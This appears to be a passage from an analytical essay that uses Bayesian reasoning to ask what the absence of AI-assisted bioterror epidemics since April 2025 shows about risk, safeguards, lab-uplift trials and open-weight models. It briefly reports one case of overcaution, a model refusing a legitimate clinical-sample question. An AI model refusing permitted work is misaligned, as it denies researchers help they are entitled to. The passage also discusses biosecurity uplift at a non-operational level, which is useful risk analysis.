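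Righetti's 1.0% also depends on AI helping far more than it did in the laboratory trial. The survey's 1.5% is the better choice for an example about the quiet period since April 2025, because it depends only on models passing a test that they have already passed.

### The four explanations compared

We assign each explanation a hazard rate. For a low threshold, we use the median expert's 0.3%, because under this explanation the capability makes no appreciable difference. We use 0.4% for working safeguards and 1.5% for short exposure. For latent danger, the rate starts at 0.3% and rises to 1.5% when the missing ingredient arrives, which we assume takes five years on average.

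The 0.4% and the 1.5% come from different scenarios in the survey, so the difference between them is not the experts' estimate of the safeguards' effect. In the scenario where the experts estimated 0.4% with safeguards, they estimated 1.25% without them. The five years is an assumption, not a survey result.

We give each explanation a prior probability of 25%. The chance of 1.6 quiet years is 99.5% if the threshold is low, 99.4% if safeguards are working, 99.2% if the danger is latent and 97.6% if exposure has been short. The figure for latent danger averages over all the dates when the missing ingredient might arrive.

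To apply Bayes' rule to the four hypotheses, we multiply each prior by the chance of the quiet period under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of all four so that the results add up to 100%. For short exposure, the product is 25% times 97.6%, or 24.4%. The four products sum to 98.9%, and 24.4 divided by 98.9 gives a posterior of 24.7%.

| Length of quiet period | Low threshold | Working safeguards | Latent danger | Short exposure |
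|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1.6 years | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 24.7% |
| 10 years | 26.2% | 26.0% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| 50 years | 32.4% | 30.8% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The quiet so far has changed the probability of short exposure by about a third of a percentage point, and the probabilities of the other explanations by less. These changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. If the raised rate were 1.25% instead of 1.5%, the probability of short exposure after 1.6 years would still be 24.7%.

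The two explanations started out equally probable, and after fifty quiet years a low threshold would be almost twice as probable as short exposure. Most people would want better odds than that before giving up a safeguard against epidemics, though they might accept them for a decision where a mistake would do less harm.

The equal priors are only a convenience. Someone who initially assigns 70% to short exposure and 10% to each of the other explanations will assign short exposure 69.6% after 1.6 years without an epidemic. Two people who disagreed in April 2025 about which explanation was right should disagree almost as much today if the absence of an epidemic is all they have learned since.

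Each column tracks a hypothesis about how things stood at the start, so the falling figures for latent danger and short exposure don't measure how safe the world is becoming. The chance that the hazard rate is raised would grow from 25% at the start to 44% after ten years, because the missing ingredient would probably have arrived by then if the danger was latent.

### How quiet counts against bolder forecasts

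Suppose someone forecast in April 2025 that there was a 50% chance of such an epidemic every year. Under that forecast, the chance of getting through 1.6 years without one is 0.5^1.6, or 33%. At the background rate the chance is 99.5%, so the quiet period favors the background rate by about 3 to 1. A person who started at even odds between the two should now give the 50% forecast a 25% chance of being right.

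The next table compares several forecasts with a background rate of 0.3% a year. Each entry shows how many times more probable the quiet period is at the background rate than under the forecast.

| Forecast chance of a catastrophe each year | Odds against it after 1.6 quiet years | Odds against it after 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.02 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |
| 13% | 1.2 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 3 to 1 | About 1,000 to 1 |
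| 90% | 40 to 1 | About 10 billion to 1 |

Quiet years therefore discredit the highest forecasts of risk first. They are already strong evidence against any claim that a catastrophic epidemic was all but certain within a year of o3's result. They are almost no evidence against the forecast of the median expert in the survey, who put the chance at 1.5% a year and would have been surprised to see an epidemic by now.

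Righetti cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years, or about 13% a year at a constant rate. Five years without such an attack would count against the forecast by about 2 to 1, but whether the years after 2005 were quiet depends on what counts as an attack. One database that Righetti uses lists 263 cases in which terrorists obtained such a weapon.

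The same 13% is the top of Righetti's range for lone-wolf epidemics with AI's help. Suppose the conditions in Righetti's scenario did hold, and someone gave a 60% probability to the central estimate of 1.0% a year and 20% to each end of the range, 0.15% and 13%. The average risk would be 3.2% a year, mostly because of the 13% rate. After 1.6 quiet years, the probability of the 13% rate would fall from 20% to 17%, and the average risk to 2.8%. After ten quiet years, the probability would be 6% and the average risk 1.5%.

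So a quiet period can lower the average risk a good deal for a person who takes very high rates seriously, even though it barely changes the central estimate. Someone who began with only the central estimate would learn much less from the same ten years. This may partly explain why people react so differently to the lack of a catastrophe. It is good reason for some relief among those who had feared the worst, but not among those who had expected a risk of about 1% a year.

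Other forecasts put most of the danger in later years. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026) gives the median forecasts of four leading AI models for a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity. They put the chance at 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. If no such disaster happens by September 2027, the likelihood ratio between this forecast and a forecast of zero will be 0.9999. A critic who thinks 6% by 2050 is far too high may be right, but the quiet year will provide almost no evidence for that view.

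## Telling a low threshold from working safeguards

Raising the trigger makes sense if the threshold is low but not if safeguards are working, and quiet years are almost useless for telling which is the case. By the experts' estimates, the hazard rate is 0.3% a year with a low threshold and 0.4% with working safeguards, so the likelihood ratio after T quiet years is exp(0.001T) in favour of a low threshold. It would take about 1,100 quiet years for that ratio to reach 3 to 1 (ln 3 / 0.001).

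There are quicker ways to tell a low threshold from working safeguards. AI researchers can switch off a model's safeguards and measure how much the model helps people in a laboratory. They can also study the models already in public use without effective safeguards, and companies' records of blocked attempts at misuse.

| Evidence | Prediction if the threshold is low | Prediction if safeguards are working |
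|---|---|---|
| Trials with the safeguards off | People do little better than with the internet | People do much better |
| Unprotected models in public use | No extra harm | Extra harm, or visible progress towards it |
| Blocked attempts | Nearly all would have failed anyway | Some would have succeeded |

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched the expert virologists that April. The models ran without their safety classifiers,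 the separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore came close to measuring how much these models could help a novice if there were no safeguards.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

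The AI may still have helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had planned the trial expecting 19% to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

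Only nine participants completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group, but we can still calculate likelihood ratios from this result. The chance of exactly this split is about 25% if AI made no difference, about 10% if it doubled a novice's chance of success, and about 0.6% if it multiplied that chance by five. The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by about 2.6 to 1, and no effect over a fivefold increase by about 40 to 1.

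Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. This fivefold difference raised the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. If safeguards are what holds the hazard rate down, removing them would have to at least double it. If the forecasters are roughly right, doubling the rate would take about a fivefold improvement among novices, and the actual trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't provide one. So for novices, the virology test looks like too low a threshold.

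The forecasters reacted less strongly. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This was probably a reasonable response, because a trial of novices leaves out trained people, whom AI may help more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

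The threshold could also be low because few people want to carry out a biological attack, even if the uplift is real. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer notes, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If so few of the people who are already capable become attackers, making some novices slightly more capable may not change much.

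Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that people with the training to cause mass death rarely want to, and that AI could give the ability to people who do. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had the motive and managed to make nerve gas, but it bungled the gas's release on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people when it might have killed hundreds. We can't learn from a trial of laboratory skills how many such groups there are, or how much AI would improve their plans.

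### Whether the result holds for newer models

The trial ended in August 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to see why the older models didn't help more. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), concentrates on the task of assembling DNA.

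Before doing any bench work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which is a problem a computer can solve. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so poor lab skills seem to have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested.

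Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 often gave bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. They acknowledge that people who used the wrong pieces might have failed in the lab anyway. Still, the finding weakens the case for relying on practical skill as a barrier. A novice's lack of skill should take longer to overcome than a model's bad advice, which can disappear with the next release.

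Some of their colleagues doubt that practical skill was ever much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, so they know what the work involves, but experienced people can forget how hard something was to learn. In the trial, only about one novice in seventeen completed the core tasks in eight weeks, though a determined person could take much longer.

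Later trials have mostly been done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one long virology exercise, the AI group did no better than the control group. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that exercise, so AI may have helped elsewhere largely by finding the right information.

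Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, ran a small trial in which novices only had to plan the work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, two open-weight models gave them no material uplift. A small trial could easily miss a moderate effect, and this one didn't test whether novices could make a virus. The result agrees with the Active Site trial but adds little to it.

The Active Site result holds for the models it covered, but it is not a finding about the models of December 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as something for the future. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, but they had overestimated AI's usefulness the first time and may have overcorrected.

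Repeating the trial would do more to settle the question than further argument. A member of the trial's team, writing for METR (2026), proposes running one about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. Even with two trials a year, the results would usually cover models that the public had been using for months. The writer considers this delay acceptable for models whose safeguards a company can tighten later, but not for releases that nobody can undo.

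### The Year 2000 bug

People faced a similar puzzle after 1 January 2000. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and cause failures in banks, power grids and telephone networks. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little then went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming.

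The Y2K bug is a better test case than most because the danger had a known date. Nearly every faulty system would reach the new year on the same night, so short exposure could explain the lack of major failures only briefly. By the end of January 2000, the serious explanations left were a low threshold and working safeguards.

In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin compared countries that made many repairs with countries that made few. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the countries that made few should have had one. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and fared about as well. Sceptics made the same comparison within the United States, where many schools and an estimated 1.5 million small businesses had done little or nothing. Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was wasted, and that waiting to fix whatever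 broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries were not alike. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, so the same bug would have done less damage there. Countries that started late could also copy methods that others had paid to develop, so low spending did not always mean few repairs.

Another reply is that the repairs spread between countries. When an American company corrected its software, customers in Italy received the corrected version too, so the countries in the comparison group also benefited from some of the repairs.

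The millennium bug did cause some failures. Thousands of card-payment machines in British shops stopped working a few days before the new year. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who worked on the problem in the 1990s, has argued that the bug was real and that there was no disaster because of the work people did.

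These replies weaken Quiggin's comparison but don't refute it. Spillovers can explain why standard commercial software worked in Italy, but banks and government agencies also had old programs written for their own use, which nobody abroad could have repaired for them. Differences between countries don't explain the outcome for the American small businesses. The record is strong evidence against the prediction that any unprepared country would collapse. It is much weaker evidence on whether a particular bank was right to fix its own computers, since the Sheffield case shows that a single uncorrected program could do serious harm.

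Whether it makes sense to wait for failures also depends on how bad a failure would be. If a shop's card machine breaks, staff can write receipts by hand until someone repairs it. An epidemic can't be fixed that easily, so a similar finding about AI would need much stronger evidence before it justified dropping the protections.

### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain to comply with harmful requests, are the closest AI equivalent to the countries that did little. If safeguards on commercial models are preventing a catastrophe, trouble should appear once open-weight models reach the same capability.

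The two groups differ in how protected they are. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version of OpenAI's model with the full public safeguards refused to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Beam's makers report that, before any tampering, it refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, the best rate among comparable open-weight models.

The difference also affects ordinary science. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test with a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered, and an expert scored the best two answers at 85%. This was only one question, but it illustrates what researchers lose to strict safeguards if the threshold turns out to be low.

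Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the best closed model had reached the same score, and found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

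The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. None of these measurements is specific to biology. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to make the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous in biology as possible. The modified model still performed worse than o3.

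If the lag in biology was three to ten months, open-weight models matched o3's April 2025 result between July 2025 and February 2026. Open-weight models at that level have therefore been available for roughly ten to seventeen months, and no epidemic of the kind in question has occurred. How much we can learn from this depends on how alike the two groups are in other respects, as with the Year 2000 bug.

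The open-weight models would need to be equally good at the dangerous work, and a similar score on a general index doesn't guarantee that. People who want to cause harm would also have to know about these models and be able to run them. Running a large model takes expensive hardware. Anyone can rent access to one instead, but some of the companies that rent out access may add their own safeguards.

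Spillovers are a problem here too. A DNA supplier that screens orders does so whichever AI model the customer has used. If screening is what prevents catastrophes, users of open-weight models won't cause any either, and someone who looked only at the models would wrongly conclude that the threshold was low. The comparison can test only the safeguards on AI models, because safeguards outside the models apply to both groups.

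The groups aren't separate populations either, because anyone whom a protected model refuses can switch to an unprotected one. Once the unprotected models are good enough, the safeguards on the others may do little to reduce risk worldwide. From then on, if these safeguards alone were holding the hazard rate down, it should rise, so a quiet period is evidence against that hypothesis. This evidence accumulates very slowly. If the hypothesis predicts a rate of 1.5% a year and the alternative predicts 0.3%, ten to seventeen quiet months give a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 or 1.02 to 1 against it.

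Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison to reveal much soon, so smaller events would be more useful. A laboratory trial could show whether an open-weight model helps novices as much as an unprotected frontier model does. Police and DNA suppliers could also record which models people had used in serious suspicious cases. If open-weight models made up a larger share of those cases than their popularity would explain, that would suggest that the safeguards on other models were turning people away.

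### Blocked attempts

Companies already record some smaller events, namely the misuse attempts they detect and stop. After Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases in September 2026, David Stiefel wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks "remain manageable precisely because companies, researchers, and governments are investing in safeguards". The cases do show that people try, which some had doubted. But they don't show that the safeguards prevented harm, because stopping an attempt prevents harm only if the attempt could otherwise have succeeded.

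Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies have a 90% chance of blocking at least one serious attempt in a year if safeguards are working. If the threshold is low, the chance might be 60%, because people who don't know that the model can't help them enough will still try. A year with blocked attempts then favours working safeguards by a likelihood ratio of 90 to 60, or 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should move to a 60% probability that safeguards are working.

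If a year had passed with no blocked attempts, the ratio would have been 10 to 40, and the same person's confidence that the safeguards work should have fallen to 20%, a much larger move. Under these assumptions, reports of blocked attempts slightly support the view that safeguards work, and their absence would have been serious evidence against it. The number of attempts matters less than people tend to assume, because a hundred blocked users who could never have made a virus are no more dangerous than one, and a company that searches harder will find more of them under either hypothesis.

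The details of a case can be much stronger evidence than the number of cases. Suppose investigators found that a blocked user had a laboratory, the materials and a plan to hurt people, and lacked only the advice that the model refused to give. If such a finding would occur in perhaps 20% of years with working safeguards and 2% with a low threshold, it would favor working safeguards by 10 to 1. Evaluators could also give a harmless version of a blocked request to people with similar training, let half of them use an unprotected model, and see whether that half makes more progress.

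The cases that Anthropic has described fall well short of this, because the users' intentions are unclear. The researcher studying bird flu may have been able to continue without Anthropic's models. There is no public record of whether the people behind the banned accounts gave up or switched to an open-weight model.

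## Danger that starts late or grows

A dangerous capability probably becomes more dangerous in the years after models acquire it, because people need time to learn what it can do, it may depend on other technologies that don't exist yet, and models keep improving. Most of the calculations so far have instead assumed a constant hazard rate, with the same danger every year from the day models acquire the capability. If more of the danger comes later, the early quiet years are weaker evidence than those calculations imply.

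To allow for a changing rate, we can cut time into short slices again. If the hazard rate at time t is λ(t), a slice of length Δt has a chance of 1 − λ(t)Δt of being quiet. Multiplying the chances for all the slices gives

P(no catastrophe in T years) = exp(−Λ(T))

where Λ(T), the accumulated hazard, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate from the start of the period to its end. With a constant rate the area is a rectangle, λT, and we get the old formula back. If the rate is 0.3% a year for three years and then 1.5% for two, the accumulated hazard is 0.009 + 0.030 = 0.039, and the chance of five quiet years is 96.2%.

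When the danger starts late or grows, the likelihood ratio for a quiet period depends on the difference between the hazards accumulated over that period under the two hypotheses. Two people can agree that a capability will add 20% to the accumulated hazard over twenty years but disagree about when. Someone who expects most of the increase in the last five years should learn little from a quiet first five.

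### A danger that has yet to start

The earlier comparison of the four explanations assumed that a latent danger's missing ingredient would arrive after five years on average and then raise the hazard rate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year.

The switching rate μ is the chance per year that the ingredient arrives if it hasn't already. An average wait of five years means μ = 0.2. The extra hazard after it arrives, δ, is 1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2% a year, or 0.012.

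In the early years, the chance that the ingredient has arrived by time t is about μt. The extra hazard we should expect at time t is therefore about δμt, which starts at zero and rises in a straight line. The area under that line is a triangle with base T and height δμT:

accumulated extra hazard ≈ μδT²/2

If the danger had been active from the start, the region would have been a rectangle with area δT, which grows in proportion to time. The evidence against a latent danger instead grows at first with the square of time. One quiet year provides very little evidence, and two provide almost four times as much.

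This approximation gets worse as the years pass. For an exact figure, we average over the dates when the ingredient might arrive. If it arrives at time s, the danger is active for T − s years, and quiet is exp(−δ(T − s)) times as probable as it would be at the background rate. If it doesn't arrive within T years, which has a probability of exp(−μT), quiet is just as probable as at the background rate. Together these give

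relative chance of quiet = exp(−μT) + ∫₀ᵀ μ exp(−μs) exp(−δ(T − s)) ds = [μ exp(−δT) − δ exp(−μT)] / (μ − δ)

For ten years the result is 0.935, compared with 0.887 if the danger had been active throughout.

| Quiet years | Relative chance of quiet, danger active from the start | Relative chance of quiet, latent danger | Years of active danger that would be equally strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
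| 1.6 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.935 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 0.787 | 0.836 | 15 |

If the danger starts after an average wait of five years, the 1.6 uneventful years since o3 matched the virologists provide less evidence than three months of active danger would. Over longer periods, the time to subtract levels off at about five years. It is larger if the danger needs more than one missing ingredient. If it needs two, each arriving independently after an average of five years, the same 1.6 years provide about as much evidence as sixteen days of active danger.

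Quiet years are also very weak evidence about whether the ingredient has arrived. If the danger is latent, there is an 86.5% chance that the ingredient arrives within ten years. A decade without a catastrophe should lower that chance only to 85.5%.

Checking whether the missing ingredient has arrived is far more informative than counting years without a catastrophe. Suppose someone names the ingredient and forecasts an average wait of five years. The chance that it fails to arrive within ten years is then exp(−2), or 13.5%, so its absence after ten years would favor a forecast that it never arrives over this one by 7.4 to 1. Ten years without a catastrophe count against latent danger by only 1.07 to 1. People who believe in a latent danger should therefore say what is missing, since otherwise nobody can use the stronger test. If the ingredient arrives, the useful quiet period starts on that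 date.

### Time to prepare

Even a fully active danger can't cause a catastrophe on its first day. Someone who decides to make a biological weapon has to learn how and then make it. If this takes d years, a plan that began when the capability arrived can't succeed until d years later, so a quiet period of T years includes only T − d years of exposure.

Righetti looked at how long attackers keep trying, because someone who persists for a year is much more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after a few weeks. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in at least a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. About half drop out each time the required effort doubles.

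The evidence for these figures is thin. In 13 past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least 46% of the plotters persisted for three months and at least 23% for a year. The true shares could be higher, because arrests ended many of the plots, or lower, because a person who loses interest after a month may never be noticed. As a rough check, Righetti also compared the estimates with how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions.

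Most would-be attackers give up early, but most successes would come from those who keep going. In the survey that Righetti draws on, the median respondent estimated that a science or engineering graduate working without AI would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. After accounting for dropouts, Righetti calculates that 63% of successes would come from people who worked for at least a year, and 85% from those who worked for at least six months.

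We can use these shares to correct the exposure since April 2025. If 15% of successful attackers need three months to prepare, 22% need nine and 63% need eighteen, the average exposure over the 1.6 years is 0.15 × 1.35 + 0.22 × 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.10, or 0.45 years. With an extra hazard of 1.2% a year, the likelihood ratio for the quiet period is 0.995 instead of 0.981. The rule of three also gives a weaker bound, because 0.45 years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate of six a year.

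This correction may be too large. An attacker who was already at work in April 2025 could have started using the new models immediately, and AI may shorten the preparation. In an invented example from Righetti, ten people are willing to spend a month on a weapon, and two of them would continue for three months. One month of work gives a 10% chance of success and three months give 50%, so on average 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets them all do three months' work in one, the average rises to five. Such AI would raise the hazard rate and shorten the delay, so a quiet period would become informative sooner.

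But the correction could also be too small. According to a study that Righetti cites, lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparatory act. That is more than five years, much longer than any of the quiet periods for AI, though nobody knows how much of that time they spent preparing. Deaths from an epidemic would take more time to accumulate, and Righetti's definition of an epidemic allows three years for this.

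In computer security, there may be almost no preparation time to subtract. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test, without needing months of study or a laboratory. An uneventful year after a new hacking capability arrives therefore contains nearly a full year of exposure, compared with possibly only a few months for a new biological capability.

### How long earlier discoveries took to cause harm

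Chemists in Germany discovered the nerve agent sarin in 1938. The Aum Shinrikyo cult carried out the first major terrorist attacks with it in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, 56 and 57 years later. A government, Iraq's, had already used sarin in war in the 1980s, but a private group with enough money, some trained chemists and a wish to kill strangers took longer to appear. Righetti notes that even Aum Shinrikyo had first tried and failed to make biological weapons.

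By 1968, sarin had existed for thirty years without being used in a terrorist attack. That record justified concluding that the risk in any one year was small, but not that terrorists would never use sarin, which they later did.

Biology has also had long quiet periods. Scientists announced in 2002 that they had synthesized poliovirus, and in 2005 that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. There is no publicly known case of anyone misusing either result to cause an outbreak. We don't know whether these are examples of delay, though people sometimes cite them as such. The misuse may still be coming, or it may never come because too few people are both able and willing. The 24 years since 2002 would favor no extra hazard over an extra hazard of 1.2% a year by only 1.3 to 1, which is too little to settle the question.

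People who collect examples like these are likely to pick striking ones. Sarin comes to mind because the attacks eventually happened, and after such a long wait. Other delays were much shorter. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in the same year as sarin, 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than seven years later. In April 2017 hackers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within a month the WannaCry attack used one to disrupt British hospitals. Discoveries that people feared but that never did any harm are easy to leave out. The sarin case shows that a delay of decades is possible, but we can't tell from it how common such delays are.

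In the fast cases, a government at war put enormous resources into the atomic bomb, and the attackers behind WannaCry could copy working software. If AI gives small groups similar advantages, by providing the equivalent of a large expert staff or letting them download most of what they need, delays as long as the one for sarin may become rarer.

### A danger that grows

A danger may also start small and get worse as models improve and more people learn to use them. The simplest way to describe this is exponential growth. If the hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at rate g, then λ(t) = λ₀ exp(gt), and the accumulated hazard is

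Λ(T) = λ₀ (exp(gT) − 1) / g = (λ(T) − λ₀) / g

The result is always less than λ(T)/g, so a quiet period of any length provides less evidence than 1/g quiet years at today's hazard rate. If the rate doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.693, and the limit is about 1.44 years. If the rate doubles every six months, the limit is about nine months, and if the rate doubles every five years, the limit is about seven years.

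This matters for the expert survey's figure of 1.5% a year, which was a forecast for 2028. Suppose the extra hazard doubles every year and will reach 1.2% a year in the middle of 2028. The extra risk accumulated between April 2025 and December 2026 would then be only about 0.4%, compared with 1.9% if the hazard had been at its 2028 level throughout. The lack of events so far would be about a fifth as strong as evidence as it would be at a constant hazard.

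Now suppose that the total hazard rate starts at 1.5% and doubles every year. It would take about 5.7 uneventful years for the evidence against this hypothesis to reach 3 to 1. That is when the accumulated hazard, which after T years is 0.015 × (2^T − 1)/0.693, reaches ln 3, or about 1.1. Allowing for the background rate hardly changes the answer.

That is a fairly short wait, but the evidence becomes strong only when the hypothesis already implies extreme danger. By then, the hazard rate on this hypothesis would be about 0.78 a year, with a two-in-three chance of a catastrophe within the next twelve months.

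The next table follows someone who starts at even odds between this hypothesis and a constant background rate of 0.3%.

| Quiet years so far | Probability that the danger is growing | Chance of a catastrophe in the next year if it is growing | Overall chance of a catastrophe in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 49% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 42% | 29% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
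| 6 | 21% | 75% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | More than 99% | 0.7% |

For the first five years, this person should become less confident that the danger is growing but more worried about the coming year, because the hypothesis loses probability slowly while the danger it implies doubles every year. After that, its probability falls very fast, and by the eighth quiet year it is close to zero.

Anyone who grew steadily less worried over the first five years would have been mistaken, because the risk was rising. But continuing to worry after the eighth year would also be a mistake, at least about a danger that had been growing at this speed.

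Nobody has measured whether the hazard rate for epidemics is growing, or how fast. It couldn't double every year for long, because the number of people who want to cause an epidemic is limited. Defences may also improve. In a discussion of the war in Ukraine on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that repeated steps can make the next one safer, because people learn how to respond. The reader also expected that many people with slightly weaker AI models could stop one bad actor with a stronger model, if they had enough practice. This seems more plausible for computer security, where defenders can install a fix within days, than for epidemics, where they may need months to produce a vaccine.

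If defences improve fast enough, the hazard rate could be highest just after a capability arrives. If the rate starts 1.5 percentage points above background and the excess halves every year, the extra hazard adds up to only about 2% over all future time, and two-thirds of it falls in the first 1.6 years. Most of the danger would then have passed, but the uneventful years would still be weak evidence about whether the capability had added any danger.

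Still, many forecasters expected AI's dangers to arrive late, and said so in writing before the current quiet periods began. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar reports that the median AI expert put the chance of this happening at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The medians for superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%.

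The differences between these medians give a rough estimate of the yearly risk, which rises after 2030 more than fivefold for the experts and nearly thirtyfold for the superforecasters. Less than 3% of the experts' total risk for the century falls before 2030, so if the rest of the decade passes safely, their forecast will score almost as well as a forecast of zero. The two groups disagree widely about the size of the risk, but both forecast this rise in advance, so it would be unfair to accuse either of postponing the danger after it failed to appear.

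### The drug-dose argument

The best-known defence of warnings that haven't come true yet is Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander, a psychiatrist, imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor accepts that 100 mg was safe but warns against 250 mg, and then against 500 mg, and the patient takes both without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

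Each time, the doctor warned only that this dose might be the deadly one, and a safe result doesn't refute that. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI when they argue that the next models don't need testing because those trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ arithmetic operations turned out to be safe.

Alexander also gives a numerical example, based on some people's worry that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more advanced arms. Suppose that on one theory each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear attack, and on the other it carries none. After three new types and no attack, the likelihood ratio is 0.98³, or about 0.94. Someone who started at even odds should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

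The risk in this example is constant at each step, so the calculation is the same as for quiet years at a constant hazard rate. In the drug example, each step is more dangerous than the last. A patient who has survived 500 mg has learned that this dose is safe for them, but much less about 1,000 mg.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave this example. Suppose you are 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. After 990 days without it, you should be only about 50% sure that it will happen at all. But if it does happen, it has to be in the last ten days, so the chance that it happens tomorrow has risen from 0.1% to about 5%. You therefore have good reason both to doubt the original prediction and to be more careful tomorrow than on the first day.

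### Whether the argument excuses any failed warning

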